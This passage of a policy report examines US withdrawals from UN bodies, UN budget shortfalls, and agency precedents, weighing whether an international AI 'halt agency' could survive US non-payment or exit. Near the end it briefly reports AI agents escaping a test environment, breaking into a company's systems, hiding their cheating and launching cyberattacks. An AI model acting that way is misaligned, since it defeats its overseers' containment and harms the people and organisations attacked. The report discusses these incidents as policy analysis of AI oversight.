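Over the same months, the United States was also working within the UN and funding parts of it. Lachter's *Trump administration touts more than $1B in UN budget cuts* (2026) reported that the administration took credit for cutting more than $1 billion from UN budgets over six months, including a $550 million cut to peacekeeping that all 193 members approved. The administration also planned to pay $725 million towards its UN debt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The United States still sent aid through UN programmes under agreements made by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, although Crozier's *Rubio's plan to trust UN with US-funded aid faces security threats* (2026) found that one agency he entrusted with the aid had dozens of security incidents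 in three months.

The United States also continued to leave bodies outside the UN. In late September it gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away from global groups*, 2026).

### Bills to leave the UN altogether

Some Republicans in Congress want to go much further than Trump has. In February 2025 Senator Mike Lee and Representative Chip Roy introduced the Disengaging Entirely from the United Nations Debacle Act, or DEFUND Act. The bill would end American membership of the UN and its agencies, repeal the 1945 law under which the United States takes part in the UN, and stop all funding. It went to committees in both chambers and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

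If the United States left the UN itself, it would lose its Security Council veto, which it could not replace by joining another organization. Trump's orders have so far kept the veto in place, and he addressed the General Assembly in person in September 2026.

### What the record suggests about a halt agency

The administration has mostly targeted bodies concerned with climate, development, gender and human rights. It has not left any organization that inspects weapons or dangerous technology. That is mildly encouraging for a halt agency, because its subject is not one the administration usually targets, and the IAEA's connection to the UN has not led the administration to leave it. Exceptions to this pattern include the arms register and, in the non-UN half of the memorandum, forums on counterterrorism and cyber security.

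The IAEA is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because most of its burden falls on other countries. The NPT recognizes the United States as a nuclear power, so the country admits IAEA inspectors voluntarily and can keep them out of sites it considers important to national security. A halt agency would impose its heaviest burden on the United States and China, and would restrict some of the largest American companies. The OPCW is a better precedent, because the United States has a treaty duty to admit its inspectors. But chemical plants are much less central to American power than AI data centres, and an administration that objects to "global governance" might accept inspections of the plants and refuse them for the data centres.

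The disputes over UNHCR and the ILO suggest that the United States might withhold funding from an agency over a senior appointment it opposed. At UNHCR, a disagreement over a deputy was enough to put American funding in doubt. Under the ISIA draft, ten of the fifteen council members could appoint a Director-General over American objections. The coalition draft avoids this problem because the appointment would need American consent.

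This evidence comes from a few cases under one administration, which has not explained why it kept most of the bodies it did. A halt agency would also start from a different position, because it would include the United States only if an American government had recently chosen to join. Keeping the United States in would be harder under later presidents. George H. W. Bush brought the country into the climate convention with the Senate's approval, and more than thirty years passed before Trump ordered an exit. Scher and colleagues think a halt could also last for decades.

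## How short of cash is the UN, and what is its reform drive changing?

UN officials warned from January to July 2026 that the regular budget would soon run out of cash. The money lasted through the summer, and in September the United States paid $725 million towards the budget. It still owed more than $4 billion for the regular budget and peacekeeping, by far the largest debt of any member. China has paid its dues in full. The UN has cut about 2,900 posts and moved others to cheaper cities, but these savings do not make members pay what they owe. A halt agency funded from the regular budget would face the same shortage. Having its own budget would avoid this, although members could still refuse to pay into it.

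### How the UN raises its money

Each autumn the Secretary-General proposes a regular budget for the next calendar year. The General Assembly's Fifth Committee, made up of all 193 member states, reviews it line by line, and the Assembly usually adopts the result in late December. For 2026 it approved $3,450,426,300, which according to IISD is $270 million, or about 7%, less than in 2025.

The Assembly divides the bill by a scale of assessments, which it revises every three years. Each member's percentage depends mainly on its share of world income, with discounts for poor and indebted countries and a ceiling of 22%. The United States is charged the full 22%, China 20% and Japan 6.9%, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report. The 2026 bills were $767 million for the United States and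 about $635 million for China, according to Louis's *UN risks going broke by August end* (2026). China's bill is less than 20% of the budget because the UN credits most members with the proceeds of a levy on staff salaries.

Peacekeeping has a separate budget, and the American share of it is larger, at 26.15%. In 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25%, so part of every peacekeeping bill goes unpaid and adds to what the United States owes the UN.

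The UN's regular budget balances on paper because member states are billed for all the spending the General Assembly approves, but the UN can pay salaries only with money it has received. Dues are owed early in the year, and the United States has for decades paid in the autumn or later because its financial year begins in October. The UN has small reserves and no authority to borrow from banks.

The UN had collected only 66.2% of its 2025 dues by the end of September that year, IISD reported. It borrowed $250 million from its Working Capital Fund to meet the September payroll, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals, according to financial controller Jose Navarro in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). It still nearly ran out of cash in December.

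### What members owe

In late January 2026 António Guterres wrote to all members that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" and that cash for the regular budget could run out by July, Newsday reported. In May the UN put the date at mid-August in a press release. On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected the money to last until the end of August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He told reporters he would get through September's meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", Louis reported.

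The date probably kept slipping because the UN had been holding back spending since January and some dues had come in. The warnings were still reasonable because two governments that owed a large part of the year's income had not yet paid.

In August the State Department told Congress that it planned to pay $725 million for the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, a total of $850 million, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). The United States paid slightly less in September, $827 million, because the peacekeeping part came to $102 million. China owed $429 million in April and had paid its regular dues in full by early October, Navarro writes.

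These payments roughly halved the unpaid dues to the regular budget. According to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026), an Indian diplomat said $1.46 billion was still unpaid in October, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and complained that one member owed over 90% of it. Uruguay had made the same complaint on behalf of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, saying the member had "the capacity to pay", according to a United Nations press release.

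| Unpaid dues to the regular budget | All members | United States | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $1.57 billion | $1.43 billion | United Nations; Newsday |
| April–May 2026 | $2.8 billion | $2.04 billion | United Nations; The Jerusalem Post |
| September–October 2026 | $1.46 billion | $1.31 billion | The New Indian Express; Legis1 |

The United States' peacekeeping debt is larger, and it grew from $2.2 billion in May to $2.95 billion on 30 September, probably because the UN sends out bills for a new peacekeeping year in July. Its total debt on that date was $4.26 billion. All members together owed more than $6.5 billion across the regular budget, peacekeeping and two tribunals in June, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The US government has put its debt much lower than the UN does.

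Very little of this debt was withheld in protest against particular UN bodies. The Jerusalem Post reported that the United States had held back about $153 million in what it calls "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. The $153 million is less than 4% of what the United States owed, so most of the shortage comes from a general failure to pay.

### When a debtor loses its vote

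Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote when its arrears reach two years of dues, and unpaid peacekeeping dues count towards that total. In August, Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 if it paid nothing beyond the planned $725 million.

It has since paid only a little more than that. Two years of American dues come to roughly $4.4 billion at recent budget levels, so the United States was close to the limit at the end of September. A modest payment before January could keep it under the limit. The Assembly can excuse a member that fails to pay for reasons beyond its control, but the United States could hardly claim that.

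The threat worked in 1999, when the United States was about to lose its vote and Congress agreed to pay $926 million in arrears over several years. In return, Congress demanded reforms and a lower American share, which brought the ceiling on any one member's share down from 25% to 22%. The present administration may care less about a vote in an Assembly that often outvotes it. If the United States did lose its vote, it would have no say over the bills the Assembly sent it, which would give Washington another reason not to pay them.

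### Refunds of money that never arrived

Until June 2026 the UN's financial rules made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to return the difference to members as credits against their next bills. This made sense when a programme cost less than expected, but the rule also applied when the UN had underspent because members had not paid. Even the members in debt received credits.

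Suppose the UN budgets $100 million every year, and one member owes 22% of it and never pays. In the first year the UN collects and spends $78 million. Under the old rule, the missing $22 million counted as unspent, so the UN had to deduct it from the next year's bills, including $4.84 million from the non-payer's. In the second year the UN would bill its members only $78 million and collect 78% of that, about $61 million, although its budget was still $100 million.

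| Year | Cash collected under the old rule | Cash collected if the UN gives no credit for missing dues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $78 million | $78 million |
| 2 | $60.8 million | $78 million |
| 3 | $47.5 million | $78 million |

The actual decline was slower, because the credits took about two years to reach members' bills and the United States paid something. The credits were still large, and Guterres called the cycle "a race to bankruptcy". The United States received a credit of about $65 million for 2024, according to Louis. Navarro cites an estimate that credits for all members would total nearly $300 million in 2026, close to a tenth of the budget.

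On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule on returning unspent money, as a four-year trial. The UN must now work out how much of its underspending came from a lack of cash, and return only the rest. Without the change it would have given back $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, about an eighth of the 2026 total, Ramanathan told reporters. It would also have lost about $225 million in peacekeeping funds in July 2026 and $900 million a year later.

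Ramanathan called the change "not a fix". As the example shows, it stops the shortage from growing but leaves the UN 22% short every year. In his view, the fix is for every member to pay in full.

### UN80

Guterres began the UN80 reform programme in 2025. It has three parts: finding savings, which has gone furthest; reviewing the many tasks member states have assigned to the UN over the decades; and restructuring the organization.

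For 2026, Guterres asked the Assembly to cut his original budget proposal by $577 million, or 15%, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Suggest Delaying Credit Returns, Call Out United States’ Payment Defaults* (2025). He also proposed removing nearly 19% of posts. The Assembly approved a smaller spending cut, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026. By October, Guterres put the number at 3,116, as Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reported. He said voluntary departures and reassignments had softened the effect on staff.

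The UN has also consolidated its payroll work, opened the first shared administrative centres in New York and Bangkok, and moved some jobs to cheaper cities. Guterres's proposal for 2027 would move posts from twelve more parts of the UN, with the largest number going to Nairobi. It would downgrade fourteen senior positions, abolish some others, and extend the shared centres to Geneva, Nairobi, Vienna and Addis Ababa.

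The 2027 proposal is about $3.3 billion, which the UN describes as a cut of $40.8 million, or 1.2%. Subtracting $40.8 million from the $3.45 billion adopted for 2026 would leave $3.41 billion, so the UN's comparison must leave out part of the 2026 budget. By either measure, the cut is much smaller than the previous year's. The Assembly normally takes its final vote at the end of December.

Mergers are harder because the bodies have their own governing boards and donors. In September 2025 Guterres suggested studying mergers of the UN Development Programme with UNOPS, which manages projects for other agencies, and of the UN Population Fund with UN Women. He also proposed closing UNAIDS, the joint programme on HIV, by the end of 2026. His October 2026 list of achievements included no mergers, but it covered only the Secretariat, the UN's central staff, so it is weak evidence that the other plans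 have stalled.

### Whether the cuts address the cause

A budget cut reduces the UN's income as well as its spending, because members get smaller bills. If the United States pays nothing, the UN loses 22% of its dues whatever the size of the budget. The shortfall would be about $760 million on a $3.45 billion budget and about $725 million on a $3.3 billion budget.

Navarro similarly objects that hiring freezes and emergency borrowing are signs of insolvency rather than reform, though he accepts that the UN has duplicated work and too much bureaucracy. New York University's Center on International Cooperation also considers the problem structural. In *Financing the United Nations* (2026), it argues that only member states can change payment discipline or the use of Article 19. The Secretary-General could still plan budgets around what members are likely to pay and decide which core functions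 to protect, instead of cutting everything by the same proportion.

In December 2025, Guterres told the Fifth Committee that the UN's cash problem would persist "regardless of the final budget approved", according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025).

The cuts could help indirectly if they persuaded Washington to pay. The administration had demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for continued support, and its largest payment came after the UN cut its budget and staff. But the State Department did not answer when Reuters asked why it was paying, and the payment came shortly before Trump's speech to the General Assembly. One payment is not enough evidence that reform restores US funding.

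### The missing successor

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and as of 5 December the UN had not chosen a successor. The Security Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the five permanent members can veto the choice. Ten secret straw polls had produced no winner, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who leads the UN's trade and development body, came first in the tenth poll, with eleven members in favour and four against, including two permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, including one permanent member. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had more votes against than in favour.

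The candidates' plans for reform are therefore still campaign positions. Grynspan has said the UN has "become too risk-averse", according to a headline in The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). That view could support bolder reform, but we can't infer from it which bodies she would merge or how she would get debtors to pay.

The UN Charter has no procedure for a vacancy in the post of Secretary-General. The Council could ask the Assembly to extend Guterres's term, or an existing official could act as caretaker. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told Reuters that without a Secretary-General the UN could continue basic operations but could not make senior appointments or "do the budget". A vacancy in January would therefore delay the UN80 work left to the next Secretary-General.

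According to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026), Guterres blamed the delay on divisions between the major powers and called the Council "paralysed". Any of the same five governments could veto a Council resolution to create a halt agency with binding powers. Their disagreement over a job that several of them may want to influence makes quick action by the Council less likely, though it does not prove that they could never agree on AI.

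### What a shortage would do to inspectors

When money for UN peacekeeping was late, Guterres asked missions in October 2025 to cut spending by 15% and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel. If a halt agency had to withdraw a quarter of its inspectors, some data centres would go unmonitored, and a state could use the gap to start a forbidden training run. If the money arrived in September, the agency could pay for new inspections, but it could not go back and carry out the ones it had missed since January.

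A UN organ on the regular budget would face this risk even if Washington strongly supported its work. It would also need the Fifth Committee to approve hundreds of new posts while the rest of the UN was losing posts. The next Secretary-General could protect inspections from cuts as a core function, but other departments would then absorb more of the shortage.

A specialized agency or a UN-related organization, with its own assessed budget, would avoid that exposure. Its members would decide how many inspectors to employ, and UN80's cuts to the Secretariat would not apply to those inspectors.

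One advantage of the regular budget is that it spreads losses. Suppose an inspectorate costs $100 million a year and the United States, objecting only to the inspectorate, withholds its 22% share of that cost. If the regular budget funded the inspectorate, the missing $22 million would be less than 1% of the UN's income, and the UN could cover it by spending slightly less elsewhere. An agency with its own budget would lose 22% of its income.

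So the better arrangement depends on what Washington is likely to stop paying for. American debts to the UN since 2025 have come overwhelmingly from general non-payment, which favours a separate budget. But a halt agency might provoke more targeted opposition because it would restrict American companies directly, and the United States has also stopped paying agencies with their own budgets, including the WHO. Still, the founders of a new agency could set its payment dates, reserves and borrowing powers in the treaty, whereas a UN organ would have to follow the General Assembly's existing rules.

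## What happened to UN agencies after the United States left or stopped paying?

The WHO, UNESCO and the ILO each lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of their core income when the United States left or stopped paying. All three cut staff but kept working. The United States returned to the ILO after little more than two years and has returned to UNESCO twice. An agency can therefore survive an American exit. Unlike these three, however, a halt agency would need access to American territory to do most of its work.

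### Money and jobs at the WHO

The United States provided nearly a fifth of the WHO's budget, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. It gave $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, mostly as voluntary payments for particular projects, as The News International's *WHO facing $2.5bn gap even after slashing budget* reported. Some programmes therefore lost far more than others. American money had paid for about a third of the WHO's emergency work, half of its tuberculosis programmes and three-quarters of its work on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

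In May 2025 the WHO's member states approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than the planned $5.3 billion (WHO, 2025). Actual spending on programmes fell less sharply at first, by $334 million, or about 9%, from 2024 to 2025.

Most of the savings came from cutting jobs. The WHO expected its staff to shrink by 22%, from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026. It cut the number of headquarters departments from 67 to 36 and moved some disease surveillance to Germany, according to the online magazine Think Global Health. It also stopped leading some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health, and left parts of its humanitarian work to UNICEF and the UN Population Fund.

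WHO's other members agreed to pay more, but not enough to replace the American dues, which were 22% of the total. *Assessed contributions* (2025), WHO's draft calculation for 2026, left out the American share instead of dividing it among the other members, and raised their dues by 20%. The draft's figures imply that total dues would have fallen from about $574 million a year to $448 million without the United States, and that the increase raised them to $537 million. Replacing the American share completely would have required a 28% increase.

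Dues were also the smaller part of the loss. The increase in dues was worth about $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*, while the United States had been giving about $650 million a year in total.

China did not fill the gap either. Liu reports in *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* that China now pays more dues than any other member, but that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. China pledged $500 million over five years, but according to BusinessWorld, a spokesperson for its mission said this included mandatory dues. China's dues for 2026 are about $138 million, and at that rate four years of dues would exceed the pledge. Germany and the United Kingdom were also cutting aid, and the Gates Foundation became the WHO's largest single funder.

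By May 2026 the WHO expected to raise 90% of its reduced base budget. In September its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the organization was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported.

Emergency work, which relies on separate appeals to donors, was in a worse financial position. Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* that it was $553 million short in May, and that the fund that pays for the first days of a response held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. The same month, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda became an international emergency. It is unclear how much the cuts slowed the response.

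The harm to people is also hard to attribute to the American exit from the WHO. In 2025 more than 2,000 health facilities in crisis-hit countries suspended work, which reduced access to care for 53 million people. But several governments had cut foreign aid, and the United States had dismantled its own aid agency. Some of those facilities would probably have suspended work even if the United States had stayed.

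### Flu surveillance with less American help

The United States also supplied the WHO with data and laboratory work, most visibly on flu. National laboratories in more than 130 countries collect samples from patients and send them to seven larger laboratories, one of them at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Twice a year, scientists from these laboratories compare the results and recommend which strains the next vaccine should contain. The WHO pays for much of the cost of shipping the samples.

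In early 2025 the CDC stopped sending flu surveillance data through the usual global channels, according to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. The CDC kept reporting human cases of unusual flu viruses, including a case of H5 influenza, as international health rules require.

The CDC itself also lost access to some flu samples. From February to July 2025 it received 427 from abroad, 60% fewer than in the same months of 2024, former CDC official Demetre Daskalakis told NPR in a report carried by The Public's Radio. Daskalakis thought foreign laboratories had become unsure whether the CDC would share its results. Shipments to the rest of the network also fell, partly because the WHO had less money to pay for them.

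The network then recovered, at least for a season. Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) cites WHO officials as saying in February 2026 that richer countries had paid for their own shipments and that the number of samples shared had risen. CDC scientists joined that month's meeting to select vaccine strains by video, weeks after the American exit took effect, and the recommended vaccine included a virus from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that the WHO has since chosen the strains for the southern hemisphere's 2027 vaccine.

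The WHO's core function continued because six other large laboratories could take on more of the work and the United States had a selfish reason to keep helping. Americans catch the same flu as everyone else, and a vaccine chosen without American data might protect them less well. Daniel Jernigan, another former CDC official, still doubted that the system could last on the WHO's reduced funding.

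### A pandemic agreement without the United States

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. UN Geneva (2025) reported 124 votes in favor, none against and 11 abstentions. The United States was still a member because its withdrawal would not take effect for months, but it sent no delegation, according to APHA, an American association of public health professionals.

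The treaty is not yet in force. Members postponed the most contentious part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. Under the annex, countries that find a new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that others develop from them. Countries can sign the treaty only when the annex is finished, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

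WHO members missed their May 2026 target for adopting the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). In September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and which laboratories and genetic databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

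The main cause of the delay is probably a dispute that began before the United States left the talks. Developing countries want guaranteed access to vaccines in exchange for their samples, while richer countries with large drug industries want to limit what their companies must give away. The American absence may still make the bargain less valuable, since many of the largest drug companies are American.

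The vote is an encouraging but limited precedent for a halt treaty. It shows that governments will negotiate a global security measure without the United States, but this agreement requires little of them, and a halt treaty would require far more. IISD notes that the agreement gives the WHO no authority to direct national policy or to require measures such as lockdowns.

### UNESCO's forty years of exits and returns

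UNESCO has had much longer than the WHO to adjust. When the Reagan administration withdrew the United States at the end of 1984, the country was paying 25% of UNESCO's dues. The administration complained of mismanagement and of proposals for a "new world information order", which Western governments saw as a threat to press freedom. The United Kingdom and Singapore left a year later. No other government replaced the money, and UNESCO eliminated hundreds of posts.

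UNESCO kept running its programmes in education, science and culture. The United States left the organization but stayed in the World Heritage Convention, a separate treaty that UNESCO administers and that protects places such as the Grand Canyon. The United States later did the same with flu, leaving an organization but keeping the part of its work it found useful.

UNESCO then did much of what its critics had asked. It elected a new director-general in 1987, dropped the information proposals and reformed its management. Britain returned in 1997, but reform alone did not bring the United States back. The Clinton administration said it favoured returning but could not afford the dues, and the United States did not rejoin until 2003, after an absence of almost nineteen years.

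The next loss came in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine and a US law forced Washington to stop paying. The United States was then paying about 22% of UNESCO's budget, according to NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO*. UNESCO froze hiring and collected emergency donations from other governments, including Qatar and Saudi Arabia. For 2014 and 2015 it approved a budget of $653 million but planned to spend only $507 million, because it did not expect the United States to pay its share. The United States remained a member but lost its vote in 2013 for not paying.

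The United States stopped paying dues to UNESCO in 2011 but remained a member until the end of 2018, when the first Trump administration formally withdrew. The withdrawal therefore cost UNESCO almost no further income. A treaty that only made leaving harder would not have prevented the loss of American dues.

In 2021, during that absence, UNESCO's members adopted the first global standard on the ethics of AI, a non-binding recommendation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken still cited UNESCO's work on AI when he argued for rejoining, warning that China would shape the rules if the United States stayed away. The Biden administration rejoined in July 2023 and promised to pay the old debt in instalments.

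Two years later the second Trump administration gave notice again. UNESCO's then director-general, Audrey Azoulay, responded that American money had fallen to 8% of the budget, that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018, and that UNESCO was not considering layoffs. Cottiero and Haggard attribute the smaller American share to an effort to protect UNESCO from "America risk".

The fall from 22% to 8% is smaller than it looks because the 22% is the American share of dues, which has not changed much, while the 8% is the American share of the total budget, including voluntary donations. UNESCO also had voluntary donors in 2011, so the American share of its total budget was already well below 22%. The change is still real and useful because other donors now pay for much more of UNESCO's work, although they can choose which projects to support and can stop giving.

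It will be clearer how well this protection works after the United States' exit from UNESCO takes effect at the end of December 2026. France, which hosts UNESCO, strongly backed the agency and said that reforms begun in 2018 had created more consensus among members, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *United States’ withdrawal from UNESCO* (2025). In September 2026, UNESCO's new head suggested that the agency could be a "moderator" in the global debate on AI risks, Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026) reported.

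### The ILO, 1977 to 1980

The ILO is the strongest evidence that an American exit can be short and can change an organization. It sets international labour standards, and each country sends delegates from its government, employers and trade unions. During the Cold War, American unions objected that the employer and union delegates from communist countries only pretended to be independent of their governments.

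The dispute began in 1970, when the ILO's director-general gave a senior post to a Soviet official and Congress responded by withholding American dues. In 1975 the Ford administration gave two years' notice of withdrawal, complaining that the ILO criticized human rights abuses selectively, condemned countries without a fair investigation and spent its time on political quarrels, including those over Israel.

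The United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO) in November 1977, and the ILO lost a quarter of its dues. It cut its spending by about a fifth and eliminated more than 200 posts. Extra payments from other governments covered only part of the loss. The ILO's annual conference continued to adopt standards, including a 1978 convention on the right of public employees to organize and a 1979 convention on safety for dock workers.

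President Carter returned the United States to the International Labour Organization in February 1980. He said that members had strengthened the independence of worker and employer delegates, investigated abuses in more countries, including the Soviet Union, and reduced the political quarrels. Carter had a reason to describe these changes generously, since he needed to justify the return. But he had also carried out the withdrawal, so he was not just reversing a predecessor's decision. Western governments and unions that wanted the Americans back had pushed for the changes, and other members had a reason to accept them because they risked permanently losing a quarter of the budget.

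### What the cases have in common

| Case | American share | What the agency cut | Who filled the gap | Core function | American return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 1977–1980 | 25% of dues | About a fifth of spending; more than 200 posts | Other governments, in part | Continued | After 27 months |
| UNESCO, 1984–2003 | 25% of dues | Hundreds of posts | Nobody on a similar scale | Continued | After almost 19 years |
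| UNESCO, 2011–2023 | 22% of dues | About a fifth of planned spending | Emergency donors, then more voluntary funding | Continued | Payments resumed after 12 years |
| WHO, since 2025 | Nearly a fifth of the budget | 22% of staff; 21% of the planned base budget | Other members and foundations, in part | Continued, with emergency work short of money | Not yet |

None of these agencies found another country to take over the American share. They survived mainly by cutting back their work, and they could choose what to cut. The WHO, for example, could leave a tuberculosis trial to somebody else and still coordinate flu vaccines.

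UN agencies have survived US departures more consistently than the United States has returned to them. Reform helped bring it back to the ILO, but it rejoined UNESCO more than a decade after that agency's main reforms, and its later return to UNESCO depended on a change of president. The United States left UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, at the end of 1996 and has never gone back. UNIDO survived, but several other rich countries also left it.

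American exits sometimes encourage other countries to leave. Within weeks of Trump's order to withdraw from the WHO, Argentina announced that it would leave too, and Hungary, Israel and Russia said they would consider it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2025). The WHO still has almost all of its members. The United States has left only a handful of agencies, which is a small sample, and it may have chosen them partly because it thought it could manage without them.

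### How far this carries over to a halt agency

The financial lesson applies fairly well to a halt agency. If it had its own budget, it could probably survive the loss of a 22% American share by cutting staff, raising other members' dues or both. It would also have less to do, because it would no longer inspect American data centres, so its survival would not show that the halt was holding.

The WHO could replace much of what it lost because flu samples from one country can partly substitute for samples from another, and a laboratory in Melbourne or London can study the same virus as one in Atlanta. But an AI halt agency's inspectors in Frankfurt could not observe a training run in Texas. They might notice unusual purchases of chips, but they could not examine the code that way.

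In the flu case, the United States kept sending scientists because it wanted a vaccine that worked for Americans. It would have a similar interest in a halt agency's findings about China, and might try to keep receiving them after leaving the agency. But China would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors if the United States could read their reports while keeping its own sites closed.

An interruption would also matter more for a halt agency than for a health programme. A health programme that resumes after two years can still vaccinate children and treat patients, although people who went without care in the meantime will have suffered. The shortest absence in the table is 27 months. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could pass the draft treaties' ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over a day. One such run would not produce a superintelligence, but 27 months would allow hundreds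 of them, and researchers would still have what they learned when inspectors returned.

The ILO's experience suggests that a halt agency might win the United States back by replacing a biased official or ending unequal treatment of American companies. These reforms would not help if Washington objected to the compute limit itself.

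## Does Washington object to the UN, or to any international limit on AI?

The Trump administration objects to both the UN and international limits on AI, but its broadest objection is to letting any outside body control American AI. It voted against a UN panel that only writes reports, and it rejected global rules at a summit it hosted outside the UN. However, it has agreed to set up a channel with China for AI incidents, and it has restricted leading American models on its own authority. Moving a halt agency out of the UN would therefore remove one American objection but not the more important ones.

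### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules or inspect anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who review existing research on the technology's opportunities and risks and report every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all member states discuss policy.

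The United States let the resolution creating them pass by consensus. But that same day it demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The American position had hardened by February 2026, when António Guterres's forty nominees to the AI panel came before the Assembly. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to return to its core missions,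 including international peace and security.

Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, also complained that the selection of panel members was not transparent and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Guterres said he had chosen the members from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. Two of the members are American professors, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of Washington.

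The dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists several initiatives that Guterres announced at the meeting, including a pledge on child safety and a Global Fund for AI. None of the initiatives it lists would restrict the training of advanced models.

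The panel's next publication, in September, was closer to the subject of a halt. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's brief on the incident warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

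The UN's accounts of the two votes give no budget for either body. Both appear to depend largely on existing UN staff and help from governments. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates for the panel, and Spain offered to host its first meeting in person. This is a cheap way to produce reports, but it would not pay for hundreds of inspectors.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, thinks Washington has misunderstood the two bodies. He told NBC News that they offer a place for cooperation and leave regulation to national governments (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). If he is right, the United States voted against a panel that had no power to limit American AI. That suggests Washington is somewhat hostile to the UN as a venue, or fears that a weak body will become a stronger one.

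### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

A halt agency's stated purpose would be to protect international peace and security, which Lovelace had named as a proper job for the UN. The Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 tested whether the administration would accept AI as part of that job.

France called the meeting, the Security Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He told the Council that AI agents had hidden their cheating and launched coordinated cyberattacks during the summer. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying they had created the race themselves.

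Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for more international cooperation than their government wants. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Altman favoured fast reporting of incidents and common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed verification systems that would let states assess advanced models, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These proposals fall far short of a halt, but they show that not all leading American AI companies oppose international checks.

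The American speaker, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, told the Council that rapid progress in AI was no reason to press the pause button, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes his warning that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios applied the warning to dialogue "in this forum and in others", so his objection extended beyond the Security Council.

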